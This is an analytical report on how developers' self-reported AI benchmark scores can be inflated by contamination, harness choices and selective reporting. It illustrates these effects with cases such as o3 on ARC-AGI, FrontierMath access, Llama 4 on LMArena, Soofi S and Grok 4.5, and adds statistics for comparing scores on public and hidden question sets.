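# Telling general capability from benchmark-specific tuning in AI developers' self-reported scores

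## What a self-reported score contains

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines it more exactly as a combination of test data, sometimes training data, and a metric, which a research community adopts as its shared framework for comparing methods. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks that a model must carry out by typing commands into a computer terminal, and the score is the percentage it completes. When a company releases a model, it normally publishes a table of such scores. Many are self-reported, meaning that the company's own staff measured them. A high self-reported score may reflect ability that carries over to unfamiliar work, preparation for that particular test, or, often, both.

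Self-reported scores descend from the Common Task Framework, which researchers in speech recognition and machine translation began to use in the 1980s. It had a public training dataset, competitors who built systems from that data and, according to Raji and colleagues, a referee who scored the results. Competitors were meant to train for the test, since it stood for one practical job such as transcribing speech. Developers still report results on common tasks in their launch tables, but they score their own models instead of relying on a referee.

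### How a developer arrives at the number

The developer passes each task to the model through a harness, the software that controls the model's prompts, tools and memory during the test. The developer then grades the answers and averages the grades. Each step involves choices, and the large developers make different ones. Google's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3.5 Flash gives single-attempt scores, averaged over several trials on the smaller benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mostly gives five-trial averages at maximum "effort", the setting that governs how long the model works on a problem. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's highest score across effort settings.

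Developers also choose the data. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate ordinary desktop software, and Claude Opus 5 scores 75.4% on it in Anthropic's table and 70.2% in OpenAI's. OpenAI explains that it used the official settings on the part of the benchmark that works offline, whereas Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading. Such changes can be reasonable. Anthropic had experts rewrite 31 of the 71 problems in CritPt, a physics benchmark, because of ambiguities, missing details or typos. However, nobody can compare the new score with scores on the original.

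The harness matters at least as much. FrontierCode, a set of 150 programming tasks, fails any answer that changes files outside the task's scope, even if the changes are helpful. OpenAI ran Astra on it with an added instruction to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity. The instruction came from OpenAI's coding product, and OpenAI says it did not optimize it for the test. Anthropic found that a similar instruction reduced Fable 5.1's out-of-scope edits, but reported its scores without one. On the extended version, Astra scored 64.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%. The ranking means little when the gap is that small and the prompts differ on the behaviour the grader penalizes. Harness effects can also be larger. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for the model under one harness and 99.9% under another. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the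 model* points out that OpenAI's table compared the higher figure with an older model's score from the less favourable harness.

A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Time and turn limits can lower a score. OpenAI reports that its older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a new hacking test with a 300-turn limit and 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. The developer also decides which results to publish, and some results in OpenAI's table come from in-house tests that outsiders cannot easily rerun. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, cited differences in data and prompting as a reason to issue its own verified scores.

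### Public, semi-private and fully private questions

Benchmark owners divide their questions into parts, called splits, that differ in who can see them, and much of the later evidence in this report depends on which split was used. Anyone can download a public set, and so can train on it. A semi-private set is unpublished, but the evaluator sends its questions to developers' servers during testing, with some risk of leakage. A fully private set never leaves the machines of the evaluator or the competition host.

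The terms come from the ARC-AGI series, in which a test-taker must infer an unstated rule from a few examples or, in the third version, work out the aim of a small game without instructions. The second version has 120 semi-private and 120 fully private tasks, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organizers report record scores only on these hidden sets. The third has 25 public games and 55 in each hidden set. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to retain semi-private data, but concedes that limited leakage may still occur over time. Google DeepMind (2026) has announced a test design meant to prevent such leakage by keeping an outside evaluator's questions in a cryptographic enclosure, so that nobody can use them to prepare a later model.

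Test sets can differ in difficulty as well as secrecy. In April 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) described the public games as the easier ones, but the Foundation's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private games. A difference in scores between two sets therefore has to be corrected for difficulty before it can count as a sign of tuning.

### The score as a sum

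It helps to write a score as a sum of five parts:

score = ability that carries over + gain from task-family tuning + gain from having seen the questions + effect of the setup + chance

Task-family tuning means training or designing a system for the kind of task a benchmark contains, without using its test questions. In an invented example, a model scores 80% on a benchmark but would score 72% on equally hard questions it had never seen, so exposure to the test questions adds 8 points. If its developer had never trained it on that kind of task, it would score 60% on the unseen questions, so tuning adds 12. The developer's harness adds another 5 points over a plain standard one, and the published run was, by chance, 1 point above the model's average. The remaining 54 points reflect ability that carries over to other tasks.

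This breakdown is only bookkeeping, and the parts may not add up so neatly because they interact. If training has already taught a model the format of a puzzle, a harness that explains the format adds nothing, so the share assigned to each part depends on the order of subtraction. Some parts can be negative, such as the effect of a tight turn limit. What counts as carried-over ability rather than tuning also depends on the claim being made. Practice at fixing faults in Python programs counts as ability if the claim is that the model fixes Python faults, but as tuning if the claim is that it reasons well.

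Chance is the easiest part to estimate. If a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of *n* independent trials, the standard error of its score is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 through Terminal-Bench 4.0 fifteen times, for a total of 990 trials, and the model scored 55.8%. The formula gives a standard error of 1.6 points, in line with the 1.6 to 2 that Anthropic reports for its models. A single pass through the 66 tasks would have an error of up to about six points. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but looser safeguards, and it scored 60.9%. The two models therefore have the same underlying ability, and the five-point difference comes from setup and chance. The difference is about two standard errors, so the safeguards probably account for most of it.

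### Five routes to a higher number

The most direct way to raise a score is to train the model on the test questions. Researchers call this contamination, whether the copies are exact or reworded. Deliberately using hidden questions is misconduct by any benchmark's standards. ARC Prize threatens to remove the results of anyone who targets its evaluation sets, announce the removal, and ban them from future testing, permanently if necessary. Accidental contamination is morally different, since developers train on huge amounts of web text that includes copies of public questions, but it makes the score just as unreliable.

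Developers are allowed, and often expected, to train on a benchmark's official training split. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-2 are meant to show the format and let systems learn the basic concepts that the puzzles assume. François Chollet, the benchmark's designer, stated in an announcement reproduced by Willison (2024) that OpenAI's o3 had trained on the equivalent set for ARC-AGI-1 before its record score on that benchmark in 2024. Such training changes the comparison with a model that has not trained on such puzzles, which is a reason to disclose it.

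A developer can also generate practice tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the procedure: the developer asks a model to invent more tasks of the same kind, has it solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats. The loop can produce millions of tasks, until almost any hidden question closely resembles something the model has practised. The Foundation believes that this happened to its first two benchmarks, "either incidentally or intentionally". The Foundation's own conduct shows why people disagree about whether training on lookalikes is improper. It gave first place in its 2025 competition, which rewards the best solver, to a team from the chip maker NVIDIA that relied on synthetic training data. Yet it tries to discount gains from the same technique on its official leaderboard for general-purpose models, which is meant to show how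 general the large models have become.

Fitting the harness to the test does not change the model. The Foundation asked researchers to build general harnesses when they could see only three public ARC-AGI-3 games, then tested those harnesses on the full public set. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no harness and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0.0% both ways. The Foundation concludes that such engineering does not transfer even to neighbouring games. Two games are weak evidence for such a general conclusion, although the Foundation reports the same all-or-nothing pattern across the set. The first result can also be read more favourably, because a model that reaches 97.1% with help must already have had much of the needed ability.

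This route is disputed too, partly because useful harness ideas tend to be built into models later. *ARC-AGI-3* cites the example of prompting a model to reason step by step, which began as an outside researcher's technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1. In April 2026 the Foundation planned to use no harness for official scores. It now reports two conditions, one with a minimal common interface and one with the memory features that each provider designed for its own model. The dispute is over where to draw the line between general features like these and a list of winning strategies for particular games.

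The last route is to publish the best of many variants. A developer may try several model versions, prompts or effort settings and report only the highest score, which is partly luck. If ten variants are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 3 points above the variants' true level. Selection misleads when the developer conceals the number of tries. It is acceptable when the developer declares it, as OpenAI does with its "maximum at any effort" note, and when customers can buy the winning setting. Effort settings also produce real differences in performance, so the best setting's lead is not only luck.

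### Two kinds of overfitting

Overfitting means learning the peculiarities of the practice material instead of something that works elsewhere. The Foundation distinguishes two forms. Task-specific overfitting covers any system whose makers knew the public ARC-AGI-3 games and then tested it on those same games, whether they trained the model on them or wrote a harness with them in mind. To show how little such a result can mean, the Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves. Domain-specific overfitting covers systems built to play ARC-AGI-3 games in general, either by training on similar games or by using a harness with strategies for that benchmark. Such a system may do well on hidden games and still be no better at anything else, so keeping the test games hidden does not by itself rule out this form of overfitting.

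The distinction rests on Chollet's argument that skill at a task depends heavily on prior knowledge and practice. A developer with unlimited training data can therefore raise a system's skill as far as it likes without making the system any better at learning. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and wants a test for which neither the system nor its developer has prepared. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about this definition, doubts that intelligence is only this efficiency, but accepts efficiency as one manifestation of it. That weaker claim is enough to make tests without prior preparation informative.

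### Whether tuning is a fault

There is a good case for task-family tuning. People acquire skills by practising the kind of task they want to be good at, and nobody thinks less of a surgeon for rehearsing an operation. OpenAI credits Astra's office work to "targeted training for professional environments", and a customer who wants spreadsheets gets a better product for it. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Benchmarks as Microscopes* that someone who builds an application needs to know only whether the system performs well on that application's task, whatever its abstract capabilities. If the benchmark resembles the job, task-family tuning has produced the ability that the score is meant to measure. A developer that did this for enough kinds of job would have a very useful model, even if it did poorly on Chollet's criterion.

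This defence works only if a score is read narrowly, as a measure of the practised skill. Saxon and colleagues themselves observe that a scholar and an answer key would both get 100% on an exam. Nobody needs coloured-grid puzzles solved for their own sake, so an ARC-AGI score is valuable only as evidence of broader ability. Practice on similar puzzles weakens that evidence. It also weakens the comparison with people, because the Foundation's human testers met each game for the first time. Developers invite the wider reading. OpenAI's launch page calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and cites benchmark scores in the next paragraph. Tuning is therefore a fault when someone offers the score as evidence of more than the practised skill. Contamination is a fault on either reading, since even the customer with spreadsheets will bring ones the model has not seen.

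The five routes should each produce a different pattern of score changes across tests. The table gives the changes expected from each route, assuming the hidden questions resemble the public ones and have not leaked.

| Source of the gain | Public questions | Hidden questions | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the public test questions | Large rise | Little or none | None |
| Training on the official training split | Rise | Similar rise | Little |
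| Training on lookalike tasks | Rise | Similar rise | Little, more for neighbouring skills |
| Fitting the harness to public questions | Large rise | Uneven: large where the same strategy works, otherwise none | None |
| Publishing the best of many variants, chosen on public questions | Small rise | The lucky part disappears | None from luck |
| Broader ability, for comparison | Rise | Similar rise | Rise |

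## Cases where tuning or access came to light later

Outsiders can rarely inspect a developer's training data or count its test runs, so most public knowledge of tuning comes from a few cases that came to light. The six below run from 2015 to 2026 and vary widely in seriousness. They include a broken submission limit and two accidental leaks. In one case, OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, the evaluator disclosed the training on the day it published the score.

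### Baidu's extra ImageNet submissions, 2015

ImageNet was the standard test of image recognition in the early 2010s. Its organizers kept the correct labels for 100,000 test photographs on a server and let each team submit guesses for grading at most twice a week, to stop teams from trying many variants and keeping the luckiest. In May 2015 a team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, reported an error rate of 4.58%, the share of photographs for which the correct label was not among the system's five best guesses. Google's best system had an error rate of 4.82%.

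About three weeks later, on June 2, the organizers announced that the Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, including more than 40 in five days. They had found this in the server's records, and they asked the team not to take part for a year. Baidu apologized and soon dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu.

A rough calculation shows how much the extra submissions could have helped. With 100,000 photographs, an error rate of 4.58% has a standard error of about 0.07 points. If the team had submitted 200 equally good variants whose mistakes were unrelated, the best score would on average have been about 0.18 points better than that variant's true accuracy. Variants of one system share many mistakes, which shrinks the effect, though a team that uses each score to guide its next change can gain more. Repeated submission could therefore explain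 much of Baidu's 0.24-point lead over Google, but very little of the system's accuracy. In December Microsoft won that year's competition with an error rate of 3.57%, so systems were still improving quickly on photographs whose labels their developers had not seen.

### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, December 2024

OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on December 20, 2024, and ARC Prize presented the model's ARC-AGI-1 results at the same event. ARC Prize ran the test itself, so the scores were verified. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 solved 75.7% of the 100 semi-private puzzles with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. OpenAI's GPT-4o had reached 5% earlier that year.

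ARC Prize labelled the model "tuned" and explained in the same post that OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. Readers could therefore take the training into account from the first day. ARC Prize also said that it had received no further details from OpenAI and had not tested a version of the model trained without the ARC-AGI data, so nobody could subtract the effect of that data from the score.

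OpenAI's staff objected to what the label seemed to imply. During the broadcast, chief executive Sam Altman appeared to say that the company had done no specific work for the benchmark, although part of his remark is inaudible on the recording. An OpenAI researcher later wrote that the model was fully general, that the ARC-AGI puzzles were a tiny fraction of its training data, and that the final version had received no extra training for the benchmark. Chollet replied that the model had adapted to ARC-AGI through the public training set, which was intended for that purpose, and that as far as he could tell OpenAI had not generated synthetic puzzles.

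These statements are compatible. A general model's training can include some benchmark practice, and Chollet did not accuse OpenAI of breaking a rule. But the size of the fraction is weak evidence of its effect. A few hundred puzzles could teach a model the format and the common kinds of rule, especially if it attempted them repeatedly and received a reward for each correct answer. OpenAI did not say whether it used them this way.

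In April 2025 OpenAI released a model called o3, and ARC Prize tested it on the same semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI said that it had not trained this model directly on ARC-AGI, though ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure likely because the benchmark is public. (The post describes the December model as having trained on 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". The wording from December is more exact: 75% of the public training set, which contains none of the evaluation puzzles.)

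The fall from 76% to 53% does not show how much of the score was due to tuning, because too much else had changed. The released o3 was a different model, which OpenAI had adapted for chat and other product uses, and it could not use as much computation as the December version. Results from the high-effort setting did not settle the question either, because the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize warned against using the figure because the answers that came back first tended to be for easier puzzles.

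The retest gives better evidence of how much of the score did not depend on direct training. GPT-4o scored 5%, the released model 53% and the December model 76%, so the released model achieved about two-thirds of the December model's improvement over GPT-4o. If OpenAI's account is right and indirect exposure had little effect, at least that much of the improvement would have happened without the 300 puzzles. The remaining third could be due to tuning, computation or differences between the models, in unknown proportions.

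The released o3 also scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor. That is consistent with tuning to the older puzzles, but also with real ability that doesn't extend to harder ones. Later models kept improving. In December 2025, ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 set, at about $12 per puzzle. The o3 run that scored 87.5% had cost $4,560 per puzzle, by ARC Prize's estimate. The semi-private questions had been in use for another year when GPT-5.2 Pro was tested, so leakage is harder to rule out than it was for o3.

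### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, 2024–2025

At the December event, OpenAI announced a second record for o3, on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI had introduced the month before. Earlier models had solved fewer than 2% of the problems, and OpenAI reported more than 25% for o3. The result impressed people partly because the problems were secret, which seemed to rule out training on them. But OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had most of the problems and their solutions.

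Epoch had not mentioned this when it launched FrontierMath in November. It added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper on December 20, the day OpenAI announced o3. The arrangement drew wide attention only four weeks later, when a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong pointed it out and said that many of the benchmark's contractors had not known of it. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch's contract had prevented disclosure until around when o3 launched, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

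Epoch published the terms later in January. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problem statements and solutions, except for a hold-out set of 50, for which it would receive only the statements. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the company downloaded the problems long after it had fixed o3's training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce.

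If McAleese's account is correct, access did not raise the score, but nobody outside the company could check that account. A developer can also benefit from access without training on any of the problems. It can compare several versions of a model on the benchmark and keep the best, or learn which branches of mathematics need more practice. Even if OpenAI did none of this, the late disclosure was harmful because for a month readers trusted the score as if OpenAI had never seen the test.

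The hold-out set allows only a weak check. If a model solves about 25% of the problems, its score has a standard error of about 6 points on the 50 hold-out problems and nearly 3 points on the other 250. The two scores would have to differ by more than about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the check would miss a moderate advantage from access.

Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10% of the problems. Many readers took this as a sign that the December figure had been inflated. Epoch said that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computation, and that it had tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. TechCrunch noted that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure, close to Epoch's. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said that the company had optimized the released model for speed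 and everyday use.

The low rerun is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. A model that had memorized the solutions would not need much computation to reproduce them, and OpenAI had said in December that the 25% came from aggressive use of computation. The rerun does support the complaint that the announced score did not describe the product customers later received. OpenAI's products caught up within months, and in August 2025 Epoch measured 24.8% for GPT-5 with its own harness. That result shows that an OpenAI model could reach such a score when someone else ran the test, but it does not remove the doubt about access, because OpenAI still had access to most of the problems.

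### Llama 4 on LMArena, April 2025

LMArena is a website that shows users answers from two unnamed models, asks which is better, and turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. When Meta released its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, it reported a rating of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it in second place. Meta described the rated model as an experimental chat version and noted in small print that it had optimized this version for conversation. Developers could not download that version, only a different model also called Maverick.

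Users noticed the difference within days, because the version on LMArena gave long, chatty answers full of emojis and the downloaded one did not. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the rating for people to check. It said Meta should have made clearer that the model had been customized to please voters, and said it would tighten its own policies. It then added the downloadable version, which placed 32nd.

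Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants, and that this one happened to do well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI group, denied a separate rumour, for which no evidence has appeared, that Meta had trained on benchmark test sets. In January 2026, however, Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist and was leaving the company, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun was senior enough to know, but he led a different research group, had fallen out with the company's leadership over its direction, and gave no figures for any other benchmark.

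The 30-place gap between the two versions is an unusually direct measurement of tuning, because both came from the same company at the same time and were judged by the same voters. The higher rank misled readers only because Meta released a different version from the one that earned it.

Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined the wider practice. LMArena let companies test unreleased models under code names before choosing which to publish. The researchers collected comparisons from the site, asked the anonymous models who their developer was, and identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested in the months before Llama 4. They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to measure how much luck can add to a score when a company chooses among variants. The copies received ratings 17 points apart.

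The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the comparison data from the site, far more than the makers of open models. When the researchers trained a small model with a large share of such data, its win rate on a test made from LMArena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is task-family tuning, and it shows that knowing what LMArena's users ask can greatly improve a model's performance on similar questions.

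LMArena disputed much of the paper. It said that any developer could test models before release, and that doing so helps them find out what people like. It called the paper's simulation of best-of-many selection unrealistic, and argued that the advantage fades because a published model keeps collecting new votes. A lucky start does stop mattering much once thousands of new users have voted, but the advantage of a style that suits voters remains, because new voters will like it as much as the old ones did. Maverick had this second kind of advantage, and no plausible amount of luck would explain its fall from second place to 32nd.

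Meta's later models have done well on tests that Meta does not control. CursorBench 4.0 is a set of programming tasks that the coding-tool company Cursor builds from real users' sessions. Meta's Muse Wonder scores 50.4% on it at its best setting, and Anthropic's Opus 5 scores 46.6%. Cursor also lists its own competing model, so it has no obvious reason to favor Meta.

### Soofi S and the GPQA questions, July 2026

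Soofi S is a language model for German and English, built by a German consortium and funded by the federal economics ministry. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek et al., 2026) reported that Soofi S beat every other fully open model in the comparison on both the English and the German averages. One of its clearest wins was on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each. It scored 43.4%, compared with 33.3% for the best of the other open models, Olmo 3 32B.

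The consortium also published its training data, and shortly after the release people found reworded GPQA questions in it, in English and in machine-translated German. The team confirmed the finding and revised its report. The questions were in a dataset called QA-base, which the team had built from reworded training questions of 25 standard benchmarks. According to The Decoder, the purpose was to teach the model the formats of the tests. The team therefore intended task-family tuning, but part of it became contamination by mistake.

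The mistake came from a default label on Hugging Face, the site from which most researchers download datasets. If a dataset has only one part, the site labels it "train" by default. GPQA has no training questions, so its entire test had that label, and the consortium's software, which selected data by label, took it as training data. Droste and colleagues accept that checking was their responsibility. Their audit found that three more benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling, had leaked in the same way, though they had reported no results on those.

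The team had watched the model's scores during training and seen nothing odd. GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain of 22 questions, during the later phase of training, which used the contaminated data. Meanwhile, a science and mathematics test, MMLU-STEM, rose by 9 points and a programming test, HumanEval, by 18. Because the reworded questions were scattered thinly through a huge dataset, they produced a slow climb that looked like learning. A sudden jump on one benchmark would have prompted an investigation.

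These numbers give a rough range for how much exposure to the leaked questions raised the GPQA score. The increase was about 11 points if the model would otherwise have learned nothing relevant to GPQA in that phase, and about 2 points if it would have improved as much as it did on MMLU-STEM. Both estimates could be off by a few points by chance, since a score of 43.4% on 198 questions has a standard error of 3.5 points. Only a second training run without the leaked questions could narrow the range, and a run of this size took about 253,000 hours of computing on advanced chips.

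Other results in the report give a mixed picture of the model's general ability. Soofi S beats Olmo 3 by almost 11 points on HumanEval but trails it by one point on LBPP, a programming test designed to avoid contamination. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, scores slightly lower than Soofi S on HumanEval but 7 points higher on LBPP. This could mean that Soofi S's programming practice was closer to the older tests, although one benchmark is weak evidence. Soofi S has a broader advantage in German, where it beats Nemotron by 15 points on a proficiency test and leads the other open models on nearly every test. The leaked science questions cannot explain the German results, but practice with German versions of benchmark formats may have helped.

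The correction was prompt and candid, but inconsistent. Droste and colleagues state that they removed GPQA Diamond from all tables and withdrew the averages for a group of benchmarks that included it, yet both still appear in the revised report. The report also gives two figures for the model's lead over Nemotron on the English average, 1.8 points and 0.6 points. For future models, the team will check each dataset against a list of approved parts drawn from the original publications, which would have prevented this leak. They will also search the training data for runs of words shared with test questions. This search works best on close copies, so it may have missed the GPQA questions, which had been reworded and translated.

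### Grok 4.5 and CursorBench, July 2026

SpaceXAI, formed when Elon Musk's SpaceX absorbed his AI company xAI, launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026. It had trained the model with Cursor, which it was acquiring. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Musk called it "an Opus-class model", after Anthropic's line of large models, and that the company's chart showed it ahead of Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* said the model was trained on trillions of tokens (word fragments) of Cursor data, which recorded how programmers and AI agents work on real software.

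Cursor left its own benchmark, CursorBench, out of the results in that post. It explained in a footnote that an earlier snapshot of the Cursor codebase had accidentally entered the training data, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on the benchmark. Cursor wrote that "the exact impact is unclear", that it had removed the data for future models, and that it was preparing a larger update of the benchmark. Without this launch-day disclosure, outsiders would have had little chance of finding the leak, since the training data is private.

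Cursor withheld the score in some places but showed it in others. The caption on its product page *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* lists CursorBench among the model's results. On the CursorBench 3.2 leaderboard, Cursor gives Grok 4.5 66.7% at high effort, with an asterisk and a warning about the leak. Anthropic's Opus 5 has the same score at that setting, but Grok 4.5 costs well under half as much per task, so a reader who skips the warning will see a comparison that strongly favours Grok 4.5.

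*Model Drop* (2026), from the newsletter Handy AI, concluded that the training set had "memorized the answers", which goes further than the disclosure. Epoch AI describes CursorBench as a set of ambiguous tasks from real Cursor sessions, such as finding bugs, restructuring code and planning changes across several files. A snapshot of the codebase from before a given change would make the model familiar with the code without revealing the solution, but a snapshot from after the change might contain the solution. Cursor has not said how many tasks concern its own codebase, or for which of them the snapshot predates the change.

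Removing the snapshot leaves Grok 4.5 with another advantage. Cursor draws its benchmark from the same kind of sessions that supplied the trillions of tokens, so Grok 4.5 was trained on this type of task more directly than any competing model could have been.

CursorBench 4.0, which introduced new, longer tasks, could have helped measure the leak's effect, but Cursor's list no longer includes Grok 4.5. Every model that stayed on the list scored lower on the new version. Opus 5 at high effort fell from 66.7% to 44.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort fell from 67.2% to 41.7%. If Grok 4.5 had fallen much further than these, the extra loss would have been a rough estimate of how much the leaked snapshot had raised its score. The later Grok 4.6 and 4.7, which should be free of the leaked data, score 40.4% and 43.9% at high effort, a little below Opus 5. Because they are different models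 on different tasks, their scores cannot show how much the leak added to Grok 4.5's, but they do suggest that SpaceXAI's models are competitive on Cursor's tasks without the leaked data.

Results on other tests support the same conclusion. According to Handy AI, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.5 a score of 54 on its combined index, 16 points above the previous Grok and 2 below Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Pro, another set of programming tasks, the model scored 64.7%, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8. "Opus-class" was therefore slightly generous, but the model was a large improvement on its predecessor regardless of what happened on CursorBench.

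### Which cases come to light

Almost none of this was apparent from the scores. Baidu's record result looked like normal progress until the organizers read their server logs. A line in a paper's acknowledgements revealed OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, and a label and a footnote disclosed the training of o3 and Grok 4.5. The Soofi team watched its GPQA score rise for weeks without suspecting anything. Llama 4 is the exception, because anyone could download the released model and see that it behaved differently from the one on LMArena.

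Openness therefore makes a developer easier to catch. Nobody could have found the GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data if the consortium had kept the data private, as most large developers do. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) also relied on open data. It reports material that works like benchmark questions in the training data of Olmo 3, the model that Soofi S was measured against. The paper uses Olmo 3 because its data is open, and presents it as a case study of modern training data in general. Counting only proven cases would make open models look the most contaminated, though this may only be because they are inspected the most.

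To illustrate how large this distortion could be, suppose outsiders discover half of all leaks in open models and one in twenty in closed ones. One known case of each kind would then represent about two leaks among open models and twenty among closed ones. The real detection rates are unknown, so six cases cannot support an estimate of how common tuning is or which developers do it most.

Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on leading models from 2023 to 2025 and compared its results with the developers' own. Most of the reported scores were close to Epoch's, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation was rare. This is good evidence against invented scores and heavily flattering setups on this benchmark. It is little evidence about contamination, because Epoch used the same 198 questions, and a model that had trained on them would do equally well in either test.

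## Comparing scores on public and hidden questions

Epoch AI's rerun of GPQA Diamond could not detect contamination. An evaluator can look for it by also testing the model on questions that its developer has never seen. If the public and hidden questions are equally hard, a model that has merely learned the public ones will do worse on the hidden ones. The public-hidden gap is the public score minus the hidden score.

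The evaluator uses the same model, harness and type of task for both sets of questions, so ability that carries over to new questions should raise both scores equally. The gap between the scores reflects exposure to the public questions, choices of harness or model version that happened to suit them, any difference in difficulty, and chance.

### The gap and its standard error

Suppose a model answers a fraction *p*₁ of *n*₁ public questions correctly and a fraction *p*₂ of *n*₂ hidden ones. The standard error of the gap is

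√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

The gap divided by its standard error is called *z*. If the model were equally good at both kinds of question, *z* would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about one time in twenty, and researchers commonly use those limits as the threshold for ruling out chance.

For example, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 in December 2024 on 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 100 semi-private ones. With six samples per puzzle, o3 solved 82.8% of the public puzzles and 75.7% of the semi-private ones, a gap of 7.1 points. The public set contributes 0.00036 to the sum under the root and the semi-private set 0.00184, which gives a standard error of 4.7 points and a *z* of about 1.5. The 95% range for the true gap runs from −2 to 16 points, so the result is consistent with either no advantage on the public puzzles or a large one. With 1,024 samples per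 puzzle, the scores were 91.5% and 87.5%, and *z* was about 1.1.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the small hidden set, so extra public puzzles would have helped little. With about 190 hidden puzzles, the same two scores would have reached the 1.96 threshold. But an evaluator using that many would have only a 50% chance of detecting a true gap of 7.1 points, and would need about 640 hidden puzzles for an 80% chance.

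Even a bigger hidden set would not have settled the argument about o3's training. OpenAI had trained the model on puzzles from the public training set, and the 400 test puzzles belong to a separate public evaluation set. Practice on the training puzzles should raise scores on the public and hidden evaluation sets about equally, so it would not show up in the gap between them. The gap is instead a way to check whether o3 had seen the public evaluation puzzles themselves.

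### Correcting for difficulty

If the public questions are easier, a gap will appear even without tuning. ARC Prize had found signs of this before it tested o3. Its *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reported five systems' scores on the public and semi-private sets. The table adds o3 and gives each system's odds ratio, which is the public odds divided by the semi-private odds. The odds are the number of puzzles solved for each one missed. The ratio compares weak and strong systems more fairly than the gap in points does, because a 4-point gap means much more at a score of 5% than at 75%.

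| System | Public | Semi-private | Gap (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's program writer, using GPT-4o | 42% | 43% | −1 | 1.0 |
| icecuber, 2020 competition winner | 39% | 17% | 22 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% | 7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| o3, six samples | 82.8% | 75.7% | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| o3, 1,024 samples | 91.5% | 87.5% | 4.0 | 1.5 |

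By this measure, o3's advantage on the public puzzles was ordinary, and slightly smaller than that of three language models tested with minimal preparation. This doesn't rule out contamination in o3, because the other models may have been contaminated too. ARC Prize pointed out that many language models train on data from GitHub, a code-sharing site where solutions to the public evaluation puzzles are available.

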